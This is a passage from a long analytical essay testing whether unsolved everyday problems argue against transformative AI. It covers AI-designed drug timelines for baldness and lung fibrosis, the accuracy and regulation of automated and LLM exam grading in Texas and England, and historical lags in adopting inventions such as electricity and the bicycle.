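Pelage's PP405 might restart growth in follicles that have stopped producing hair, which the DHT blockers cannot do. It is meant to activate dormant stem cells by changing how they use energy, and Pelage says that hair has grown from such follicles. The evidence so far is thin, because the company's mid-stage trial had 78 participants and was mainly meant to check safety. Among men with more advanced hair loss, 31% of those who used PP405 had at least 20% denser hair after eight weeks, compared with none on placebo.

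This measure is also relative, so a man with very little hair needs few new hairs to gain 20%. The result comes from a subgroup of a small trial, and Pelage calls the measure exploratory, meaning that the trial was not designed to settle the question. In a larger trial that began in 2026, Pelage plans to enrol about 600 men, treat them for 12 months and count only the thicker hairs, which should give a much clearer answer. Since the last man to enrol must also complete 12 months of treatment, the full results cannot arrive before the second half of 2027.

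Absci, an American company that designs drugs with generative AI, is testing an antibody called ABS-201. It blocks the receptor for prolactin, a hormone better known for its role in breastfeeding. In June, Absci (2026) published the first results in people, from 32 healthy volunteers who each received a single dose of the antibody or a placebo. None had a serious side effect. The antibody's half-life was at least 65 days, so patients might need only two or three injections over six months.

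Absci did not report whether anybody grew hair, because this part of the trial tested safety. The company has since begun giving repeated doses to people with pattern hair loss. It expected early signs of whether the antibody works in the second half of 2026 and fuller results in early 2027. ABS-201 is the only one of these candidates designed with modern AI, and is the furthest from approval.

### From molecule to pharmacy

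Another AI company, Insilico Medicine, took much less time to find a drug than to get it into a mid-stage trial. It needed only 12 months and about 115 compounds to find garutadustat, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, which it selected in January 2022. It then spent four years on laboratory work, two safety trials and preparations for the mid-stage trial. In January, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in that trial had taken the drug.

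Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. One AI program identified TNIK, a protein that nobody had previously linked to such scarring, as the drug's target, and another designed a molecule to block it, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

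Rentosertib has also shown some sign of working. In a trial of 71 Chinese patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is encouraging, but 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, and each group was small.

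The late-stage trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial's first patient on September 9 and plans to treat 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if things go well. That would be late 2029 or 2030, after many of today's patients have died.

No single drug here has a published date for every stage, but together they give a rough total:

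| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the molecule | Garutadustat | 1 year |
| Test it in the laboratory and for safety in people, and prepare a mid-stage trial | Garutadustat | 4 years |
| Go from mid-stage results to a late-stage trial | PP405 | about 1 year |
| Run the late-stage trial and win approval | Rentosertib | 3 to 4 years |

The stages add up to nine or ten years, even though the molecule in the first row came from a fast AI-assisted search. This total assumes that nothing fails, and it leaves out the mid-stage trial and any earlier research into the disease, which took more than ten years for PP405. On this schedule, a drug that reached pharmacies today would have been designed in about 2017, and one designed today would arrive in about 2036. Even if AI could find the right molecule in an afternoon, the remaining stages would take eight or nine years.

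Sceptics could object that a transformative technology should shorten the other stages too, and the dates partly support this. Rentosertib's patients take the drug for only one of the three or four years before approval. Most of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients, analysing data and waiting for regulators. Money and planning also cause delays. The American company Eirion announced safety results for its hair drug ET-02 in January 2025 but does not expect to start the next trial until 2027 (Eirion Therapeutics, 2026). Better software, more money or faster regulators could remove much of this waiting.

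Some of the delay would remain. A hair drug might need two months of observation after a first dose, six months to show that it works and a further 12 months to show that it is safe. Those trials would take 20 months even with no gaps between them. A much faster system might therefore deliver a drug two or three years after an AI designed it, instead of nine or ten.

### What a cure for baldness would be worth as evidence

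Suppose that AI became able to design a cure for baldness this year and that it transforms the economy in 2031. On the present schedule, the cure would arrive about five years after the transformation. Baldness would be unsolved in December 2026 whether or not a transformation was coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A cure could arrive ten years before the transformation only if AI had learned to design it almost twenty years before. If approval took only three years, AI would still have to learn this thirteen years before the transformation.

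The long failure to cure baldness counts against the claim that biology was already advancing at a transformative pace in 2005 or 2015. Drug companies have had a known cause, a simple measure of success and tens of millions of potential customers since the 1990s, and they still have no cure. The failure is much weaker evidence against AI tools that are a year old, because no drug they designed could have finished its trials.

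If regulators approve clascoterone for baldness, treating that as a sign of rapid AI-driven transformation would be the same mistake as treating continued baldness as evidence against it. Clascoterone was already in late-stage trials for acne in November 2015, years before researchers could use AI chatbots. Minoxidil is older still, and the research behind PP405 also began before today's AI. Any of these drugs could succeed even if AI never changed the economy much.

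If ABS-201 works, that would be better evidence, because it would show that AI can help design a drug that grows hair. But one good antibody developed on the usual timetable would not show that medicine as a whole had sped up. It would be far more surprising if a company designed a baldness drug in 2027 and regulators approved it in 2029.

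## Exam grading, where machines existed before schools trusted them

A grading program needs no clinical trial. A school could install one and compare its marks with the teachers' own within days. Teachers still grade in the evenings long after such programs appeared, so slow testing cannot be the only thing keeping everyday problems unsolved.

Machines have been able to grade multiple-choice exams since the 1930s, when Reynold Johnson, a schoolteacher from Michigan, worked out how to detect pencil marks by the electric current that graphite conducts. IBM began selling a machine that used the idea in 1938. Multiple-choice tests suit machines because the answer key determines which answers are right, so the machine only has to find the marks.

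Essays have no such key. In 1966 Ellis Page, an American education researcher, described a program that graded them without understanding the text. It measured features that tend to accompany good writing, such as the number of words and their average length, and weighted each feature using essays that people had already marked. Its marks agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. From 1999, a person and a similar but more sophisticated program each marked every essay in the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. If the two marks were far apart, another person decided.

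Length and rare words are signs of good writing only while candidates aren't using them to impress a grading program. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a generator that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial grading programs gave the results high marks, though a human examiner would have noticed the nonsense within a sentence or two.

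Many of these programs were also built for a narrower job than most teachers do. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, explains that research on essay scoring mostly dealt with the writing quality, rather than the content, of pieces of about 300 words. Separate research dealt with the content of answers two or three sentences long. A history teacher has to judge content and writing together, over several pages.

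### Comparing one grader with another

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same mark. This can mislead, because two graders who give nearly everyone a B will often agree by luck, and because a near miss counts the same as a huge error. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more. To calculate it:

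1. Square the gap between the two marks for each script, and average the squares.
2. Pair every mark from one grader with every mark from the other, as if someone had shuffled the scripts, and average the squared gaps again. This is the disagreement to expect by chance.
3. Divide the actual average by the chance average, and subtract the result from 1.

kappa = 1 − (actual squared gap ÷ chance squared gap)

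Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here are invented marks out of 5 for eight scripts, from a teacher and three programs:

| Grader | Marks for the eight scripts | Same mark as teacher | Actual squared gap | Chance squared gap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Program A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
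| Program B | 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 75% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Program C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Program B matches the teacher more often than Program A does, but it has a lower kappa because it is two marks out on two scripts. Program C is only one mark out on average, but its kappa is zero because its marks don't distinguish good scripts from bad ones.

Kappa also depends on how much the students differ in ability. If they all write about equally well, even randomly paired scores differ little, so the same grading errors produce a lower kappa. Kappas from different exams are therefore only roughly comparable.

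### How closely people agree

Any comparison with a teacher's marks assumes that the teacher is right. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how English exam boards check their examiners. Senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for certain answers before marking starts. The board then mixes these answers into each examiner's ordinary work, typically as about 5% of it, and the examiner doesn't know which they are. According to Schools Week, examiners had a 95% chance of giving a physics question its definitive mark, but a 50% chance in English.

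Errors on single questions partly cancel out over a whole exam, but they can still push a student across a grade boundary. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong* takes its title from figures Ofqual published in 2018. "Wrong" is a strong word, because the definitive mark is itself a senior examiner's judgement, and another might have chosen differently. Tes reports that in every qualification Ofqual looked at, students had a better than 95% chance of getting within one grade of the definitive grade. The 2018 update of Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* indicates that marking in England is about as consistent as marking elsewhere, and that it did not improve or worsen between 2013 and 2017.

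A program cannot be expected to agree perfectly with a human examiner, since another human examiner wouldn't either. It is fairer to expect the program to come as close to the definitive mark as a typical examiner does. By that standard, a program could count as having solved the marking of English essays even if it gave a different mark from the senior examiner on half the questions.

### What language models can mark

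Older programs needed hundreds or thousands of marked answers before they could grade a new question. An LLM needs only the question, the student's answer and some instructions, so professors can now seriously consider using one for a class of forty.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models on marking physics work, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did best on 1,151 school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. When given the official solution, their kappa against the majority view of three human markers was 0.85 to 0.91. On 771 longer university exam questions, without a solution, it was 0.55 to 0.66.

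Of the AI models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average error on the short questions, at 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 5.1% for individual human markers. The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers judged each of them against a majority mark they had helped set. But older AI models, not students, wrote the answers, and Yeadon and colleagues treat their results on these questions as an upper limit on what a school could expect.

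When the models were given deliberately false solutions, their average errors rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks, partly because they marked down correct answers that did not match those solutions. A mistake in a professor's answer key might therefore make a whole class's marks wrong, although the models still ranked the answers in roughly the right order.

Essays were much harder to assess. The test used 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Without any examples, the models gave marks about 14 points out of 100 lower than the human markers did. After seeing five marked scripts, they came within 3 to 6 points of the human average on a typical script, but their ranking of the scripts was almost unrelated to the humans' ranking. Like Program C, they had learned the usual mark, and a program that gave every script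 a mark in the mid-60s would probably have done about as well.

The human markers hardly agreed on the order of the scripts either. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, pairs of human markers averaged 0.05. Most of the scripts had similar marks, which makes them hard to rank. These essays can't show whether the models are bad judges, because the human markers produced no consistent ranking to compare with the models' rankings.

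OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* provides a better test. At three British universities, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays that they had written for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The study compared the combined marks of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
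| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The Cambridge kappa is close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers. The other two are lower, and nobody knows exactly why. The modules, students and marking habits all differed, so one university can't rely on another's results.

The models had two biases. They marked too close to the middle, giving several points less to an essay that a person had marked at 75 and several points more to one marked at 50. This does the most harm at the boundaries that decide who gets a first-class degree and who fails. They also gave slightly higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, while the human marks showed almost no such pattern. Page's program had a stronger form of this second bias sixty years earlier.

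Having the same model mark an essay again does not correct its bias towards middling marks. When the researchers had 100 essays marked repeatedly over five days, each model gave the same mark between 84% and 99% of the time. Consistent marking is fairer than erratic marking, but a consistent bias affects every student. Combining the three models did not remove the bias either.

The researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose their instructions to the models and then included that fifth in the final results, which may slightly overstate the models' performance. On the other hand, AI companies have released stronger models since both studies. The results are good evidence that AI could not reliably replace a human essay marker in early 2026. They also show that AI may be unable to mark exams even when it can take them, an ability the economist Bryan Caplan once bet against.

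### Texas, where a program marks most answers

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on its state school tests, known as STAAR. The engine is trained on answers that people have already scored and imitates their scoring. State officials say it differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a scoring engine that scores every answer and people who then independently score about a quarter of them. These include a random tenth, answers that look unusual, and answers the engine scored with low confidence. When a person scores an answer, that score is final. In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. Essays of fewer than nine words automatically got zero.

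The agency assessed its own system and concluded that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. It also has a strong financial reason to keep the system. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), the agency says that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

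Many schools are unhappy. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that more students scored zero on written answers when the engine first came into use, although the agency pointed to other causes, such as the number of students retaking the test. Schools asked the state to rescore 2,758 reading tests in spring 2024 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Human reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in the 2026 round, about one for every five requests.

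That doesn't mean the engine gets a fifth of its scores wrong, because schools pick the tests that seem most likely to gain. They do so partly because they pay $50 whenever a score stays the same, as KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) explains. Fewer than 0.5% of all written answers changed. People had given 42% of the scores that later rose, although they mark only about a quarter of the answers. But the engine passes them many of the hardest answers, so these figures can't show whether people or the engine mark better.

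Even very short answers can be hard to grade. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed answers of a word or phrase that the scoring engine had not marked. The agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first". Someone has to decide whether a reading test should accept that spelling, and a faster computer would not make the decision easier.

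### England, where a person must decide

In summer 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, and exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, according to Ofqual. AI could save much of this work, but the rules do not allow exam boards to use it as the only marker.

Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in September 2023 that AI could not be the sole marker of learners' work. It warned that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain, which better technology could fix. It also said that its rules require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking", so even a much better AI wouldn't qualify unless Ofqual changed the definition. Ofqual does allow a computer to apply fixed rules that human experts have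 written, which it doesn't count as AI.

In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), two staff members wrote that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training examiners and checking their work. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, and the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* says Ofqual's approach "remains the same". That month Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, planned to tell a conference that AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, according to Dyson's *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026).

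British universities set their own rules for degrees. A proposal from the London School of Economics, LSE (2025), would let AI help with parts of marking but leave academics to decide every mark. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from the vocational awarding body NCFE, also allows AI help but requires assessors to review every submission in full. Under a rule like NCFE's, AI might save a professor some time on writing comments, but the professor would still have to read every submission.

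The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, classes AI that evaluates what students have learned as "high-risk". The Act allows such systems but requires their makers to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

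### Appeals and responsibility

Students often challenge their marks. EdCentral reports around 330,000 challenges to GCSE, AS and A-level grades in 2024, of which almost 75,000 led to a new grade. Ofqual (2019) says that exam boards should not replace one legitimate mark with another. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a reasonable examiner could have given the original mark, which is easier if the reviewer knows why the examiner gave it.

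An LLM can write a justification for any mark, but that justification may not describe how the LLM reached the mark. Williamson points out that experts can fully trace how the older feature-counting programs produce a mark, but not how a neural network does. The programs that are easiest to explain are also the kind that Perelman's nonsense fooled, which leaves exam boards with an awkward choice.

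Human examiners can't always explain their marking accurately either, but AI is easier to test for bias. An exam board could submit the same essay to a model a thousand times, changing only the spelling or a few phrases, and measure any bias directly, which it can't do with an examiner. But a board that finds a bias still needs somebody to answer for the marks already given. Williamson says it is an open question how much human involvement is enough for accountability, and notes that thorough human review could cancel out the savings.

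### When students use AI too

An accurate mark is useless if a chatbot wrote the essay. English exam boards proved 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier, according to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says*. The true number is almost certainly much higher. Bauckham said that, when asked to be honest, students admitted using AI and begged him not to tell their teachers, according to Chowen's (2026) *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham*.

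According to LBC, Bauckham also said that time was probably running out for long unsupervised essays with no other assessment attached. Schools could supervise the writing, or question students about their work afterwards. Both take more of a teacher's time, so AI may reduce the work of marking essays but make it harder to check whether students can write them.

Marking thirty scripts also shows a teacher what the class has misunderstood. The OPRAISE researchers held focus groups with 25 staff and students, some of whom said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, because they wanted a teacher to have read it. The sample was small, and students who wait weeks for two lines of feedback might feel differently, but a more accurate program would not satisfy those who want a teacher's attention.

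### Three reasons for one pile of scripts

Professors still mark exams themselves because AI's ability is limited, because they lack permission to use it, and because of the purpose of grading. Only the first reason is direct evidence about the technology.

Essay grading does provide evidence against rapid transformation. AI agreed with the official degree class on only 35% of essays, which is poor, and a sceptic can fairly ask why software that reads so fluently cannot reliably recognise an excellent essay. The evidence is much weaker for short answers with a clear key, where the best models are close to human markers, and multiple-choice tests provide none. The essay results also come from early 2026 models, so they are little help in predicting how long the weakness will last. If AI learned to mark essays well only a year before a transformation, its current failure would not much lower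 the probability of a transformation within ten years.

Rules on machine grading vary far more than the technology does. Texas lets a program decide the scores for most written answers in its state reading tests, while England requires human judgement, even though exam boards in both places can buy much the same software. A forecaster can use the English rule to help judge how quickly institutions will adopt AI, which affects how quickly AI can change the economy, but not to judge whether AI can do the grading. If teachers keep reading scripts because they want to know their students, the grading left for them to do isn't an unsolved technical problem.

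## What past inventions left unsolved

We can use history to test the everyday-problems argument as a forecasting rule. Under this rule, if ordinary problems remain unsolved, no transformative technology will arrive within, say, ten years. We can apply it to 1800 or 1900 and compare the forecast with what happened next.

### Simple inventions that came late

The rule works only if simple inventions usually come before spectacular ones. The most popular counterexample is the wheeled suitcase, which supposedly nobody thought of until after the 1969 Moon landing. Another is the can opener, which was invented decades after the can.

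A curator explains in Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) that the suitcase story is wrong. American inventors were patenting wheeled trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1867 a painter named Louis Ransom patented a cylindrical trunk that travellers could roll along the ground. The collectors' site Retrowow lists a wheeled suitcase that Theophilus Hokkanen patented in 1921, one with folding wheels from 1929, and a British product, the Portable Porter Rol-y-case, from 1963. The site found no evidence that anyone sold the two 1920s designs.

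People had the idea of putting wheels on luggage long before they had much use for it. Porters carried the bags, and many men thought it manly to carry their own. Bernard Sadow, the inventor in the popular story, explained in his patent that passengers in large modern terminals often had to handle their own luggage and walk long distances, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His suitcase was top-heavy and hard to turn. Wheeled luggage became standard only after an airline pilot, Robert Plath, patented an upright version with a telescoping handle in 1991 and travellers saw flight crews using it. The heavy suitcases of 1965 therefore reflected the airports and fashions of the time, and had almost nothing to do with progress in rocketry.

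The comfortable bicycle came late, after steam had already transformed long-distance travel. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of progress, traces human-powered vehicles back to a Venetian engineer's description from the early 1400s. For the next four centuries, inventors tried to build carriages driven by pedals or ropes, but these were too heavy to be practical. In 1817 a German baron, Karl von Drais, built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. Pedals became common in the 1860s, the first successful model with a chain appeared in 1885, and inflatable tyres followed in 1888. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* points out that the decades after 1820 were full of other inventions, such as locomotives and steamships.

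Crawford argues that neither bad roads nor competition from horses can be the main reason for the delay. Roads improved after bicycles became common, partly at the request of cyclists, and horses cost more to buy and had to be fed. He finds it more plausible that a practical bicycle needed better metalworking and rubber, and that inventors were slow to stop copying the carriage. But this doesn't explain why hardly anyone was experimenting earlier, so he also looks to the wider economy and culture. Poor societies have few people with time to invent and few customers for inventions. Drais had a comfortable government post that left him free to tinker.

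The economic historian Anton Howes puts more weight on culture. In *Is innovation in human nature?* he argues that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them. His main example is the flying shuttle. Weavers had always passed the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, from hand to hand. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box on each side of the loom to catch the shuttle and attached a string to jerk it across, which made weaving much faster. The invention needed no new science or materials, yet millions of weavers had missed it for about five thousand years. Howes saw the same thing at a conference where everyone's name tag kept flipping over and only one person out of hundreds thought of writing their name on the back.

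A sceptic in 1732 could have argued that people who had not improved the loom in five thousand years were hardly about to transform the economy. That forecast would have been right over the next ten years but wrong over the next fifty, since historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to around 1760. Nobody could have told from the long stagnation in weaving how long the forecast would hold.

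In a later blog post, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford warns against calling an invention late without checking that every part and material was available earlier. He had described Drais's machine as wood and iron, both ancient, until a reader told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings. He also thinks long gaps are more surprising when an invention would obviously have helped a major industry. By that standard, the flying shuttle is a stronger example than the suitcase or the bicycle.

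These cases refute the idea that simple inventions always come first. They can't show how often simple inventions come late, because people chose them for being late, which is another selection effect. They are also poor analogies for baldness and back pain. A cure for either would obviously be welcome, and researchers have run hundreds of trials, so lack of interest or imagination is unlikely to be the main reason neither is solved.

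### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is a better comparison for AI, because it was a broadly useful technology that eventually changed both work and home life. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove factory machines. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach half. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos, or electric generators, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting a remark the economist Robert Solow had made about computers in 1987.

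In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The whole system turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. If the engine broke down, everything could stop. Factories moved from steam to electricity in three stages:

1. *Line shaft drive.* The owner replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
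2. *Group drive.* Several motors each turned a short shaft that served a group of machines.
3. *Unit drive.* Each machine had its own motor, and wires replaced the shafts.

The first stage of electrification saved little money. Small workshops often found electricity cheaper than steam, but a large plant could usually run a big steam engine for less. The economist Tim Harford writes in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* that many factory owners still chose steam until about 1910.

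The large gains came with unit drive, because owners no longer had to arrange the machines around a shaft. They could place the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-storey building, and rearrange one department without stopping the others. But this meant building a new factory. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked and didn't pay to replace. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, as large regional power stations took over from generators in individual plants.

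Electric motors provided just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute this faster growth partly to motors and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had raised real industrial wages by 50 to 70% and so given employers a strong reason to get more from each worker.

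In 1900, almost every home still lacked electricity. Someone who concluded from this that electricity would not transform the economy soon would have been right about the next ten years and wrong about the next thirty. Homes without electricity were at least direct evidence of how slowly it was spreading, while an unrelated problem, such as the lack of a cure for baldness or back pain, would have been no help.

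### How long adoption takes

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its wide use. Economists who estimate it for many countries usually measure only the time until a country first uses the technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that this took 45 years on average, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

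Records of when a country started using a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. Use normally climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent start. For example, inventors patented a steamboat in the United States in 1788, and the shape of the American curve for steam and motor ships implies that adoption began in 1813, a lag of 25 years. In a 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn reported a median lag of 35 years and an average of 47. They also found that the lag was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

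Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend the method to 31 technologies and get an average of 41 years. Their estimates vary enormously:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
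| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These averages include many poor countries, so they overstate how long people in rich ones usually wait. They also depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and solar power from the first silicon cell, which was far too expensive for most uses. Later starting dates would make both lags much shorter.

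Even so, solar power has a longer lag than electricity, so not all new technologies spread quickly. The fastest ones in the table carry information over equipment that people largely had already. AI that people use through their phones could spread about as fast as the internet did, but AI that needs new factories, robots or hospital procedures may take much longer to have an effect. Resolving most of the complaints in the everyday-problems argument depends on changes of that second kind.

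### The century that changed the home

Sceptics' best historical evidence comes from the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In deBoer's summary, Gordon argues that the inventions of roughly 1870 to 1970, including electricity, indoor plumbing, the internal combustion engine, refrigeration and antibiotics, improved human life more than anything before or since. The share of American household budgets spent on food fell from about half in 1870 to about 15% in 1970, and the rate of death in childbirth fell by 99% between 1900 and 1970. These gains can't be repeated, because a home can gain running water only once.

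Computing has done much less for the home. People still heat their houses, cook and travel in much the same ways as in 1970. Computing also looks slow compared with electricity. Electric motors came to dominate American factories about 45 years after a factory first used one. On the same schedule, computing should have transformed the economy by about 1990, 45 years after engineers completed ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer. Harford reports that productivity had picked up only "a bit" by 2000. Some companies gained a lot from computers, mainly those that reorganised their work around them, as the better factory owners had done with motors.

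Gordon's thesis is therefore strong evidence against the claim that computers had already transformed material life by the time he wrote. But it poses a problem for the everyday-problems argument, because the household improvements came long after the inventions. In 1860, ten years before Gordon's great century began, Americans were still carrying water and lighting their homes with flames. By 1900, thirty years into it, infants were still dying in large numbers and few homes had electric light. Even Nordmann's grandmother, an early buyer, got her car 39 years after cars were invented.

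A family applying the rule in 1860 or 1870 would have concluded that no transformation was near, when the greatest one Americans have experienced was about to begin.

A sceptic could reply that the transformation should be dated from when people felt it, perhaps the 1920s. A family in 1910 would then have had some warning, since electric light was spreading through the cities and fewer babies were dying than ten years before. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The warning signs in 1910 were partial improvements from the technologies that were about to transform the home. A list of unsolved problems would have looked much the same as in 1860.

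DeBoer also concludes that because change on this scale has happened only once, we should not expect it again soon. But one case is too few to estimate how often something happens, and the industrial revolution is a second case under the definition of transformative technology used here. We can't get the benefits of installing plumbing a second time, but that doesn't limit what AI can do.

### Scoring the rule

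There has never been a time without unsolved everyday problems, so the rule gives the same forecast in every year. Here is how that forecast would have done in five cases:

| Year | What the rule would have ruled out for the next ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Electricity transforming industry | Right for ten years, wrong within thirty |
| 1901 | Powered flight | Wrong by 1903 |
| 1939 | A nuclear chain reaction | Wrong by 1942 |
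| 2005 | Tiny robots that repair the body from inside | Right, and still right in 2026 |
| About 2010 | A 3D printer in most homes | Right, and still right in 2026 |

Yudkowsky cited the forecasts about flight and the chain reaction in arguing against Aaronson. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. He and Fermi knew the technical obstacles as well as anyone alive. Someone reasoning from household complaints would have made the same mistakes with much less information.

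The rule is better at predicting transformation than invention. Hardly anyone's life changed when the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and air travel did not become affordable for most Americans until the middle of the century. Nuclear energy led to terrible weapons and supplies some of the world's electricity, but it has changed daily life far less than the industrial revolution did. A sceptic who said in 1939 that atomic power would not transform the home within ten years would have been right, and so would one who made the same forecast in any decade since. The rule is therefore a bad guide to whether AGI is near, but a somewhat better guide to whether AGI will quickly change how people live.

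Kurzweil and others expected a great deal from molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines and materials atom by atom. In 2008 Nordmann mocked the idea of "nanorobots that can swim in our bloodstreams", and such robots are still not part of ordinary medicine. 3D printers were supposed to let families print the plastic goods they used to buy at Walmart, but most families still buy them. DeBoer adds the paperless office, which was expected to arrive with the personal computer, and fusion power, which for seventy years people have expected within the next twenty years.

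The rule would have given the right answer in all of these cases, but only because it rejects everything, similar to how the hypothetical exam-marking program gave every exam a 3.

### Do 95% of new technologies disappoint?

A sceptic could argue from the failures of past technologies alone, without citing everyday problems. The economist Bryan Caplan (2023) did this in *AI Bet!* after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. He wrote that "the base rate for new techs grossly overpromising and underdelivering is at least 95%", and bet $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. AI has since solved problems far harder than a midterm, so the bet looks poor.

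Caplan allowed that AI could be an exception, so one bad bet doesn't refute his claim about base rates. The larger problem is that he gave no data for the 95%, and it is not obvious whether he was judging technologies by their broken promises or by their effects. The internet and the personal computer would be failures by the first measure and successes by the second. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies such as Boo.com and Webvan when the dotcom bubble burst in 2000, but the internet went on to change shopping. The personal computer failed to abolish paper but ended up on nearly every desk.

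To get a reliable figure, a researcher would have to choose the technologies before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every invention that a popular science magazine featured in 1975. A list made from memory would be unreliable, because people forget most of the flops and stop thinking of the successes as technology. The researcher would also have to record what enthusiasts promised and by when, and allow enough time for adoption. Anyone who judged electric light in 1899, about twenty years after Edison's bulb, would have seen it in 3% of homes and might have called it a failure.

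The sample would also need to be large. If 19 out of 20 technologies disappointed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from about 75% to nearly 100%. The chance of success could then be as high as about 25%, five times the 5% seen in the sample. With 190 failures out of 200, the range for the failure rate would narrow to between 91% and 98%.

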